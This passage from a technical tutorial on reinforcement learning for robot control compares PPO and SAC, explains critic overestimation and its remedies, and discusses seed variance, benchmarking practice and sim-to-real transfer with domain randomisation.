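A need for guarantees can justify fitting a model even when data are plentiful. Schoellig and colleagues note that a fitted linear model can come with bounds on its errors, which a designer can use to compute a controller that stabilizes every system within those bounds. Model-free training has no built-in equivalent.

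An engineer who is still unsure can try both approaches on a rough simulation and count the steps each one uses. The simulation should include the real system's delays, noise and motor limits, because a test on exactly linear equations will favour the fitted model. If the excess cost is falling as 1/N, where N is the number of rollouts, the engineer can extrapolate from a short run. Going from 10% above the best cost to 1% would then take about ten times as many rollouts.

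A fitted model also needs testing on data that was not used to fit it. In the delay example, the prediction errors would vary with the previous action, so plotting one against the other would reveal the missing term. Accurate single-step predictions are not enough, because small errors can build up over a long rollout. The engineer should also run the computed controller and compare its measured cost with the cost the model predicted.

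If the two costs disagree and nobody can find the missing term, the model may still provide a starting policy. In the delayed system, the gain of 0.703 keeps the system stable even though it came from a wrong model. A model-free search can therefore use that gain as the stabilising first policy that the LQR guarantees require, and move from it towards 0.45.

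## Choosing a training algorithm and keeping training stable

An engineer who trains a neural-network policy without a model usually chooses between an on-policy method, most often PPO, and an off-policy method such as SAC. SAC can learn from much less experience than PPO, but its training breaks down more easily. *QTOP* (2026) reports that PPO is still the most common choice when thousands of simulations run in parallel, and that off-policy methods struggle there without modification.

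### PPO: limited changes from fresh data

In the one-state LQR system, a single oversized step moved the gain from 0.2 to an unstable 2.69, even though the slope was exact. A neural-network policy can fail in the same way. The danger grows when the algorithm takes several steps on one batch, because the batch describes only the policy that collected it.

PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. For an action u that the robot took in state x, let

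w = π_θ(u | x) / π_old(u | x)

be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The ratio starts at 1. PPO changes θ to raise the average over the batch of

min( w Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

Here Â is the estimated advantage, measured in rewards, so positive values are good. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and ε is often 0.2.

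Suppose Â is 2. Raising w from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 2 to 2.4, but raising w further to 1.5 leaves the objective at 2.4, so this action no longer contributes to the gradient. If Â is −2, lowering w raises the objective only until w reaches 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction. If an action with Â = −2 has become more likely and w is 1.5, the objective is −3 rather than the clipped value of −2.4, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

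In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested the clipping rule on seven simulated tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping scored 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best version that penalised large policy changes instead of clipping them scored 0.74. Without either, the score was −0.39, because the policy for the Half-Cheetah task ended up far worse than a random one.

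Clipping does not strictly limit how much the policy changes, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating it as a safety guarantee. An update for one state also changes the network's output in other states, which can push a ratio past 1.2. Once a good action's ratio is above 1.2, its own gradient is zero, so it does not pull the ratio back.

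PPO estimates advantages with a critic V. The error of the critic's one-step prediction is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

and the advantage estimate is δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ and so on to the end of the collected segment. Setting λ to 0 relies on the critic after a single step, while λ = 1 uses all the measured rewards in the segment, which are noisier. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each later term counts about 6% less than the one before.

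After a few updates the batch is out of date, because its advantages were estimated for an earlier policy. The ratio w could in principle correct for the mismatch, but it soon varies too widely. If the average command to every joint moves by half a standard deviation of the policy's noise, the ratio has a standard deviation of 4.4 on a robot with 12 joints and about 37 on one with 29, so a few steps would dominate the average.

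PPO therefore discards the batch and collects another, which uses up a lot of experience. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) describes a setup in which 8,192 simulated robots take 24 steps each. The algorithm makes 20 updates over five passes through those 196,608 steps, then deletes them.

### SAC: a critic trained on stored data

SAC keeps each step in a *replay buffer* as a state x, an action u, a reward r and the next state x′. The record stays valid when the policy changes, because the system's response to u in state x does not depend on which policy chose u. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out the full algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. Its critic Q(x, u) rates an action in a given state, and training reduces the average of

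( Q(x, u) − y )²

over steps drawn at random from the buffer. This is the *Bellman loss*. The target is

y = r + γ [ min( Q̄₁(x′, u′), Q̄₂(x′, u′) ) − α log π(u′ | x′) ]

The value of an action is the reward it earned plus the discounted value of what follows. The algorithm draws the next action u′ from the current policy rather than from the buffer, so old data can train a critic for a new policy. SAC trains two critics from different random starting weights, and Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are slowly changing copies of them. The target uses the lower of the two copies' predictions.

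The last term is SAC's *entropy* bonus, which rewards randomness and is large when the policy chooses an unlikely action. The *temperature* α sets the bonus's weight, and the algorithm adjusts α during training to keep the average randomness near a chosen level.

SAC updates the policy by following the slope of the critics' predictions with respect to the action, so as to raise the lower of the two predictions plus the entropy bonus. This can move the policy towards an action that the robot has never tried, if the critics predict a high value for it, whereas REINFORCE and PPO can only make the actions it has tried more or less likely according to how they turned out.

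Reusing data this way greatly reduces the amount of experience needed for training. Haarnoja's team trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk on hardware in about 160,000 steps, or roughly two hours. That is fewer steps than the PPO setup above collects for a single batch, though the robots and tasks differ.

### How an overestimated action spreads

*Bootstrapping* means using one prediction as the target for another. Sutton and Barto's "deadly triad" is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and a critic that generalises between states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains that off-policy training may not update the predictions used in the targets often enough to correct them. Training can diverge even without a neural network. The paper cites Baird's 1995 example, in which a linear critic diverges on a task with only a few states.

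Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99, and ignore the entropy bonus. A policy that never falls then has a value of 100 in every state. Under this policy, state A leads to state B. In B, the robot could also lunge, which it has never tried. The lunge would make it fall about 91 steps later, so its true value is 60. The critic has no data on the lunge and happens to predict 110.

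The policy update moves the policy towards the lunge, because 110 is more than 100. The buffer contains many steps from A to B, and their target rises from 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 to 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9. At the next update, the state before A gets a target of 109.8. When the excess has spread back to fifty steps before B, it is still about 6.

The error can also grow. A network does not store a separate number for each action, so raising the prediction at A changes the prediction for the lunge as well. If the lunge's prediction rises by 1.2 whenever A's rises by 1, the updates go like this:

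| Update | Prediction at A | Prediction for the lunge at B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 110 |
| 1 | 109.9 | 121.9 |
| 2 | 121.7 | 136.0 |
| 3 | 135.6 | 152.8 |
| True value if the robot lunges | 60.4 | 60 |

Each increase is about 19% larger than the last, so the predictions diverge. If the lunge's prediction rose by only 0.5 for each increase of 1 at A, it would level off near 120, which is still wrong. Either way, the predicted value rises while the policy gets worse.

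Trying the lunge on the robot would show its actual value. But if the buffer holds a million steps, a thousand new ones make up only 0.1% of each batch, and the old steps from A to B keep producing inflated targets.

A critic's predictions can mislead the policy even if they start out unbiased. If ten actions are each worth exactly 100, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest prediction averages about 107.7. A policy that follows the highest prediction therefore tends to favor actions the critic overestimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) measured this effect on two simulated walking tasks and found that an off-policy critic's predictions were clearly higher than the returns the policy actually earned.

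### Remedies

**The lower of two critics.** In the ten-action example, taking the lower of two independent critics' predictions for each action cuts the average overestimate from 7.7 to about 3.4. The rule gives values that are too low for actions the policy did not select for their high predictions. This does less damage than overestimation, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and the error does not spread. Fujimoto and his co-authors built the rule into TD3. When they removed it, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d, but rose slightly on Half-Cheetah.

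In practice, the two critics share a replay buffer and training targets, so their errors are not independent. If both overestimate the value of an action, such as a lunge, the minimum of their estimates is also too high. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that two critics are often not enough for humanoids, whose many joints leave large regions of possible actions without data.

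**Target networks.** The slow copies Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ typically move 0.5% or 1% of the way towards the current critics at each update. When the prediction for the lunge jumps from 110 to 121.9, a copy that moves 1% rises by only about 0.12. This slows the loop and gives new data time to correct the error, but does not remove it. In tests on the simulated Hopper, Fujimoto's group found that predictions settled at similar values with or without slow copies while the policy was fixed. When the policy was also learning, fast-changing targets made the predictions diverge. TD3 therefore updates the policy only once for every two critic updates.

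**Normalisation and bounded weights.** An unfamiliar action can produce unusually large signals inside a network, and large weights amplify them into extreme predictions. Normalisation rescales the signals to a standard size, and weight normalisation resets each set of weights to a fixed length after every update. If a layer receives 256 signals with a root-mean-square size of 1, and each set of weights has length 1, none of its outputs can exceed 16, whatever the action.

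A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the targets. Fewer updates give errors fewer chances to feed back into the targets, but the critic then has to learn more from each update.

**Bounded target actions.** Lu, Dun and colleagues (2026), whose method *FastDSAC* shares its name with a different method, attribute much of the instability to rare, extreme choices of the next action u′. They keep u′ close to the policy's average action when computing targets, without changing exploration. On four simulated humanoid tasks, their method kept improving, while FastSAC, a fast version of SAC, learned quickly at first and then became unstable. They suggest that large batches make the problem worse by including more extreme actions, but the share of such actions in a batch stays the same, so batch size may not be the cause.

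### FlashSAC

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies and was tested on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators. Its main configuration runs 1,024 simulated robots in parallel and makes two updates for every 1,024 new steps (a settings table in the paper gives half that rate). Each update uses 2,048 steps from a buffer of up to ten million, so the algorithm uses each step about four times. The version for a single simulated robot makes one update per step with batches of 512, so it uses each step about 512 times.

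To learn enough from so few updates, FlashSAC uses networks with 2.5 million parameters, compared with the usual 0.2 to 0.5 million. A larger critic normally makes bootstrapping less stable, so FlashSAC applies normalisation throughout the network and keeps weight vectors at a fixed length. Its critic also predicts probabilities for 101 possible total rewards between −5 and 5, and the algorithm rescales the rewards to fit this range. The predictions can still be wrong, but they cannot keep growing like those in the table above.

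The researchers varied the design on four tasks: turning a cube with each of two robot hands, and walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid on flat ground and on rough ground.

- Larger batches, larger networks and fewer updates all made learning faster by the clock.
- A bigger buffer helped up to ten million steps. With 50 million, learning slowed because the algorithm drew recent steps less often, although the final score could be slightly higher.
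- Adding the stabilising components one by one to a plain network kept the weights and gradients from growing and improved the scores. Weight normalisation, the last addition, brought only a modest gain. The components went in in a fixed order, so the test does not show what each would do alone.
- Holding each random disturbance for several steps, instead of drawing a new one every time, sped up learning and raised the scores. The chosen amount of randomness made little difference between 0.05 and 0.25.

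PPO did about as well as FlashSAC on 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, which have few joints. On ten tasks with humanoids and multi-fingered hands, FlashSAC reached higher scores in less time, even though PPO trained for 200 million steps to FlashSAC's 50 million and used about three times as much computing. This is likely because FlashSAC's buffer holds actions from many earlier policies. For one of the hands, a million steps from the buffer covered a much wider range of positions and actions than a million from the final policy.

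The team then trained walking policies for a physical G1 with 29 joints. Walking on flat ground took about 20 minutes of training with FlashSAC and 3 hours with PPO. Climbing 15 cm stairs took about 4 hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 hours with PPO.

These times do not isolate the effect of the algorithm. According to the main text, both methods had identical reward weights, but the appendix lists different ones. For example, FlashSAC's reward penalises torso tilt 26 times as heavily as PPO's, and only PPO's has a penalty of 200 for ending a rollout with a fall. For the simulated benchmarks, the researchers estimated training times by adding separately measured simulation and update times.

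Sabatini's team reached a less favourable conclusion about SAC's speed. They trained SAC with rewards written for PPO. After several corrections, SAC matched PPO's reward on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, but took more wall-clock time. They attributed this to larger networks, a lower learning rate and more updates per step than PPO. But their SAC made only about one update per 1,000 steps, fewer than FlashSAC, so the update rate does not explain why the two papers disagree. The papers also used different networks, hardware and rewards.

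### Training time and experience

An algorithm can train quickly and still need a large amount of experience. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares several algorithms on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. PPO finished 20 million steps in 7.3 minutes. SAC took 34.4 minutes and TD3 took 81.8, although the off-policy methods used only 1.8 to 9 million steps. The simulator produced about 45,000 steps a second for PPO, so collecting new data took very little time, and most of the off-policy methods' training time was spent on work other than simulation.

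The ranking would reverse if the vehicle trained in real water. At 50 actions a second, 20 million steps would take 4.6 days and 1.8 million would take 10 hours. At the same rate, the 50 million steps that FlashSAC used on each benchmark would take over 11 days, and PPO's 200 million would take 46 days.

The number of parallel simulations also affects comparisons. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO with 2,048 parallel simulations often reached good performance in less time than SAC, although it needed more steps. SAC ran in its default configuration, so the result compares two common setups and does not show how fast SAC could be.

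PPO is a sensible first choice when simulation is fast and the robot has few joints. An off-policy method is worth the extra care when each step is slow or expensive, as on hardware or in a simulator that renders camera images. FlashSAC's results also favour off-policy training for humanoids and robot hands, even in a fast simulator.

### Warning signs in the training log

The most useful check on a critic is to compare its predictions with the policy's actual returns. Fujimoto and his colleagues averaged the predictions over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return of 1,000 rollouts. A rougher check needs no rollouts. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value exceeds 100, so the first prediction of 110 for the lunge was already visibly wrong. With SAC, the engineer has to allow for the entropy bonus, which can push a correct value above that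 limit.

| Sign in the log | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted values rise while measured returns stay flat or fall | The critic is overestimating and the policy is following its errors | Fewer updates, slower target networks, the lower of two critics |
| Weights or gradients keep growing | Critic errors may be building up | Normalisation, bounded weights |
| Returns peak early and then decline | Noisy targets, or a network that has stopped adapting to new data | Bounded target actions; keep the best saved policy |
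| With PPO, action probabilities change far more than usual in one update | The step is too large | A lower learning rate or fewer passes over each batch |
| The policy's randomness drops to almost nothing early on | Exploration has stopped too soon | A higher entropy target or bonus |
| SAC sends joints to their limits from the start | The permitted range of actions is too wide | Ranges based on the joint limits, and less initial noise |
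| Predicted values are too low although the robot rarely falls | The program may be treating time limits as falls | Separate flags for time limits and falls |
| Reward is high but the robot moves oddly | The reward leaves something out | Video of the rollouts, and separate measures of success |

PPO programs usually measure the change in action probabilities with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the old and new policies are identical. Sabatini's PPO setup adjusts the learning rate to keep the KL divergence near 0.01. On a robot with 12 joints, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to moving each average command by about 4% of the standard deviation of its noise.

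Time limits are easy to confuse with falls because simulators restart the robot in both cases. In the upright-robot example, a program that treats the time limit as a fall gives the last step a target of 1 instead of 100, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states. SAC repeatedly draws the faulty step from its buffer. Sabatini and colleagues fixed this by storing the state just before the restart, so the critic can re-evaluate it at each update.

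## Judging whether a training result is reliable

A training log can look good because the run was lucky, and luck can also distort published scores, which often average only a handful of runs. A high average may also mean that the researchers tuned their own method more carefully than its competitors, or picked tasks that suited it. Even a fair comparison doesn't show how far the best method falls short of the optimal policy if that policy is unknown.

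### Luck of the seed

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different methods. Results also varied between three published implementations of TRPO, which scored about 1,940, 830 and 210 on the same task with the same network size.

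Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that 3 to 10 runs were still the norm. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that a dependable median score took 50 to 100 runs. Because few teams can do that many runs, they recommended publishing intervals instead of single numbers. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs fewer runs than the median.

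Some papers that Agarwal and colleagues examined reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one. This made one algorithm, CURL, appear better than an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much PPO and SAC vary from run to run. They trained each algorithm 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for 10 million steps per run with PPO and 1 million with SAC. A run's score was its average return over all training episodes, so both slow learning and a poor final policy lowered it.

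On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded these runs. In a simplified example where 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the range is 193 to 927. That range excludes every failed run and extends above the best score. The standard error is only 37. It measures uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows, regardless of how often training fails.

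A standard deviation summarises bell-shaped data well, but many of these results were lopsided or fell into two clusters. Only about 32% of them passed a test for normality. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore measure the spread with percentiles:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score)

The denominator is the range of possible scores on the task, or the observed range if the limits are unknown. In the example, where scores can run from 0 to 1,000, the spread is 80%. In the researchers' tests of supervised learning, such as training a network to classify images, the spread never exceeded 5%. They also recommend plotting the learning curves of the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because an average curve may not match any of the runs.

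They used the measure to test the effect of normalisation inside the networks. Normalisation narrowed the spread for PPO, especially when they combined two forms of it. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They also checked the median score, because the spread can narrow when every run fails. They left all other settings at their defaults, so the test does not rule out a benefit for SAC after retuning.

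A further comparison on 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite added the model-based method TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2. Scores in the table are percentages of the maximum.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Median score | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 5th-percentile score | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Spread, on 21 tasks | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
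| Tasks where even the 95th-percentile run scored below 20 | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

TD-MPC's scores varied least, and it outscored both PPO and SAC while using a twentieth of PPO's data and half of SAC's. The algorithms ranked the same by spread when Tanaka and Mahmood scored only the last 100,000 steps, so TD-MPC's smaller spread did not come just from learning early. This supports the earlier advice to consider a learned model when data are hard to collect.

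However, the spread figures leave out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm failed in nearly all its runs. TD-MPC failed this way on 17 tasks, more than a third of the total. The comparison also measures training in steps, not computing time, and PPO ran without the thousands of parallel simulations that engineers often use with it.

### How many seeds are enough

If 30% of runs fail, the chance that three seeds all succeed is 0.7³, or 34%. With five seeds it is still 17%. An engineer needs nine seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and 29 seeds if only 10% of runs fail. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

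In *CRAX*, a paper on a fast simulated benchmark for learning under safety limits, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean final score. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, then narrowed slowly as more were added.

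On the hardest tasks, the interval's width stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds because some runs learned nothing useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore poor evidence that a method is consistent.

Comparing two methods takes more seeds than describing one. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula is

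n ≈ 16 σ² / Δ²

where n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, gives 16 seeds for a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Those figures correspond to a σ of about 5 points. In Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison, PPO's standard deviation averaged about 11 points, so detecting a 5-point gain over PPO would take roughly 80 seeds per method.

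An engineer who needs only one working controller can manage with fewer training runs. If three of ten runs fail in simulation, the engineer loses some computing time and keeps a policy from one of the others. The chosen policy then needs fresh tests, because the best of ten scores is partly due to luck. The failure rate matters much more on hardware, where a failed run can damage the machine.

### Uneven tuning

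Settings such as the learning rate and network size can affect a score more than the seed does. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in offline learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and never tries its policy during training. The researchers trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets.

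The algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL with published settings but below it after tuning. Scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, though the two kinds of variation were about equal among the best quarter of settings. Running more seeds with a poor setting therefore gives a more precise estimate of a score that tuning could have improved.

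Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 settings per algorithm. On continuous-control tasks, this was enough to find most of the possible improvement, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize. The study is only indirect evidence for online training, where the settings also affect which data the algorithm collects. In an online example from CRAX, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three PPO-based methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had outperformed them.

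Tuning can also inflate the chosen setting's score. Suppose an engineer runs 50 equally good settings once each, and the standard deviation of scores between seeds is 5 points. The best setting will score about 11 points above its true average. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this error.

Classical controllers often get less tuning than learned ones. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier comparisons on quadrotors (drones with four rotors). Several compared a trained policy with a classical controller hand-tuned for hovering. In some, the classical controller also lacked information about the path ahead.

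In their own simulations, they trained a policy with PPO and automatically tuned the eight gains of a classical controller. Both controllers used the same reward and practice paths, and both received the next ten target positions. On a plain quadrotor, PPO scored 14.2 out of 15 and the classical controller 13.4. When the quadrotor carried a fixed arm, the classical controller scored slightly higher, with 13.8 against 13.6.

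The learned policy recovered from a disturbance faster than the classical controller but kept a small error afterwards, while the classical controller's error fell to zero. When the quadrotor had 1.09 seconds to reach a ball, the policy caught every ball and the classical controller caught 37% of them. With two seconds, both caught nearly all. Comparing a policy with a well-tuned baseline can therefore show which part of a task benefits from learning.

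### The choice of tasks

A method can rank first on one task and last on another. Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms on four simulated robots. DDPG, an off-policy method, had the highest average on Half-Cheetah and the lowest on the other three robots.

Testing on more tasks makes a ranking of algorithms more stable, but slowly. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets and checked which algorithm came first. The winner differed from that of the full collection about 25% of the time with 10 datasets, 21% with 15, and about 10% with 25. By searching through the subsets, they also found that any of three algorithms could come first, depending on which 10 to 12 datasets were used. A researcher who chose tasks after seeing the results could have declared any of the three the winner. For an engineer with one machine to control, results on a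 similar task are more useful than an average over many unrelated ones.

### Tasks built backwards from their solution

With LQR, researchers can measure how far a policy is from the optimum, but only for linear systems. *Converse optimality* produces nonlinear tasks with known solutions. The designer chooses the optimal value function first and then calculates a system for which it is correct, rather than fixing the system and the cost and trying to calculate the best policy.

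A system with one state shows how this works. Let the next state be f(x) + u, where u is the action and f is still unknown, and let each step cost x² + u². The designer decides that the lowest possible total cost from state x will be 1.774x². That total must equal the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state, under the best action:

1.774x² = x² + minᵤ [ u² + 1.774 (f(x) + u)² ]

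The best action is u = −0.64 f(x), which makes the minimum 0.64 f(x)². The equation then holds only if f(x)² = 1.21x². One solution is f(x) = 1.1x, the linear system used in earlier sections, whose best gain is 0.703. Another is f(x) = 1.1|x|, which is nonlinear but has the same optimal cost. Its best action is −0.703|x|.

With several states, the designer can also rotate f(x) by an angle that depends on the state. This makes the parts of the system affect one another in complicated ways, but the optimal cost is still known exactly. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems with random noise and uses it to generate tasks that resemble robot arms and vehicles. The paper's program accepts a task only if each state has a single best action, the cost equation holds at a grid of test states, and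 the system stays within bounds under the optimal policy.

The learning algorithm never sees the solution. After training, the evaluator calculates the *optimality gap*:

gap = (cost of the learned policy − optimal cost) / optimal cost

In the linear one-state system, gains of 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0 give costs of 5.47, 2.21 and 26.3, respectively. A ranking puts 1.1 first, but comparing its cost with the lowest possible cost shows that it is still 25% too high.

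*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares five algorithms on tasks with a known optimum. TD3 came closest to the optimum on robot arms with random starting states, while PPO came closest on arms with a fixed start. PPO was also near the optimum on vehicles that respond to commands with a delay, but the other four algorithms, including SAC and TD3, were far from it. A ranking alone would not have shown that even the second-best algorithm controlled the vehicles badly.

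Ouerdane and colleagues also compare two versions of PPO that differ only in their optimiser, using 160 generated tasks. The variance of the two versions' results, measured relative to the optimal cost, differed by a factor of about 2.6. The significance test assumed bell-shaped data, which Tanaka and Mahmood found to be uncommon in this field, so the result is less certain than its p-value of about 0.00002 suggests. The arm and vehicle tasks also lack sudden contacts, so, as with LQR, a good result on them is weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a walking robot.

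### The minimum to report

Anyone who publishes a training result, or relies on one, should have at least the following information:

- The number of seeds and the final score of every run. Ten seeds are a reasonable start in simulation, but a small difference between two methods needs many more.
- The worst runs and the share that failed, with a definition of failure written before training. With only five or ten runs, the lowest score is more informative than an estimated 5th percentile.
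- The tuning budget for each method, including how many settings the researchers tried and how many steps and hours each run took. The final scores should come from new seeds and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, from test scenarios that played no part in the tuning.
- The result of a simple controller, such as LQR or a few feedback gains, tuned for the same cost with the same information about the task.

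## Training in simulation and moving to the real system

Most of the training results described so far come from simulators, and most learned controllers for physical machines also start in simulation. Each attempt on a real machine uses time, equipment and energy, and often needs a person to supervise it and reset the machine, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026). A failure can also damage something or leave the robot in a position it cannot continue from.

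Simulation avoids these problems and is usually, but not always, faster. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone's policy on 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes. A *tokamak*, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, is much harder to simulate. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours for a million steps, which represent only 17 minutes of plasma. Simulation was still the better choice because the early policies could repeatedly lose control of the plasma without harming anything.

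### A policy that is stable only in the simulator

Training in a simulator produces a policy that is good for the simulator's equations. Give the one-state system an input strength b:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + b uₜ, with u = −kx

The simulator assumes b = 1. If a training run stops at k = 1.9, each step multiplies the simulated state by 1.1 − 1.9 = −0.8, so the deviation changes sign and shrinks by 20%. If the real motor is 20% stronger than the simulated one, the multiplier becomes 1.1 − 1.2 × 1.9 = −1.18. The deviation then grows by 18% a step and is 27 times its original size after 20 steps, a failure that would not appear in the training log.

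The system is stable when bk lies between 0.1 and 2.1. A gain of 1.9 therefore tolerates an input at most 10% stronger than expected, while the simulator's best gain, 0.703, tolerates one almost three times as strong as expected. In some other systems, such as the two-state example of Lee and colleagues, the optimal controller operates much closer to the edge of stability.

### Measuring delays, motors and sensors

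The most direct way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to measure the real system and correct the simulator. For the one-state system, an engineer can estimate b from recorded inputs and states and use that estimate in the simulator. Fitting a model for a model-based controller involves the same kind of estimation.

Delays and actuators need particular attention because simple simulators often leave them out. A simulator may apply each action instantly and in full, but a real robot's sensors, computer and motors take time to respond. Ter and colleagues warn that even small delays or modelling errors can make a learned policy unstable on hardware. In the one-state system, a one-step delay lowers the largest stable gain from 2.1 to 1. An engineer can measure the delay by sending a sudden command and timing the response, then delay each simulated action by the same amount. An actuator model can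 add the motor's lag, its voltage limits and any low-level controller between the policy and the motor.

### Randomising the physics

Measurements have errors, and machines change with wear and load. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by training one policy on many versions of the simulator. Before each rollout, the program draws a set of physical quantities ξ, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from ranges that the designer has chosen. Training then minimises the average cost over these draws:

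J_DR(θ) = E_ξ [ J(θ, ξ) ]

Here J(θ, ξ) is the expected cost of the policy with parameters θ under physics ξ. The policy usually does not receive ξ as an input, so the same parameters have to work for all the sampled systems. Over 20 steps, the gain of 1.9 has a cost of 13 at b = 1 and about 8,800 at b = 1.2, so training moves away from this gain if the samples include b = 1.2.

The protection has a drawback. If the designer draws b from 0.2, 1 and 1.8 with equal probability, the best single gain is about 0.94.

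| Input strength b | Cost at k = 0.703 (trained on b = 1) | Cost at k = 0.94 (trained on all three) | Cost with the best gain for that b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.93 | 1.77 |
| 1.8 | 1.54 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Average | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Randomisation lowers the average cost by more than a quarter, mostly by improving control when the motor is weak. If the real motor strength is 1, the randomised policy's cost is 9% higher than that of a policy trained only at that strength. At 1.8, its cost is nearly twice that of the same policy trained only at 1. A policy can have a low average cost and still perform poorly on some of the sampled systems, so the designer should also check the worst results.

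Randomisation only varies quantities already in the simulator's equations. Suppose the designer draws b from between 0.8 and 1.2 and puts almost no weight on control effort. Training then produces a gain of about 1.1, and in every simulated system the deviation shrinks by at least three quarters in each step. But if the real action arrives one step late, the deviation grows by about 5% a step. The rollouts could not have shown this problem, because varying b does not reproduce a delay.

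Randomising over a very wide range can protect against a missing effect by accident. Any gain that keeps the system stable for all strengths from 1 to 2.1 must lie between 0.1 and 1, and all of those gains also keep it stable under the one-step delay when b = 1. The designer can't rely on this, because it only works if the missing effect happens to require the same reduction in gain as the randomised one.

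### Curricula, recent history and real data

Randomisation makes the task harder, and a new policy may fail so often that it learns little. A *curriculum* starts with an easier version of the task and increases the difficulty as the policy improves. The designer might begin with flat ground and small penalties, then add slopes and raise the penalties.

A policy can also adjust to the conditions if it receives recent observations and actions. In the one-state system without noise, a single step reveals the input strength:

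b = (x₁ − 1.1x₀) / u₀

A policy with this information could switch to the best gain for the motor it is driving, and its average cost would approach the 4.0 in the last column of the table. With noise, it would need more steps. Neural-network policies can learn such a rule from a list of past observations or from an internal memory. However, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) caution in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that policies with memory may specialise in the simulator's particular dynamics. They gave memory only to the critic, which is needed during training but not on the machine.

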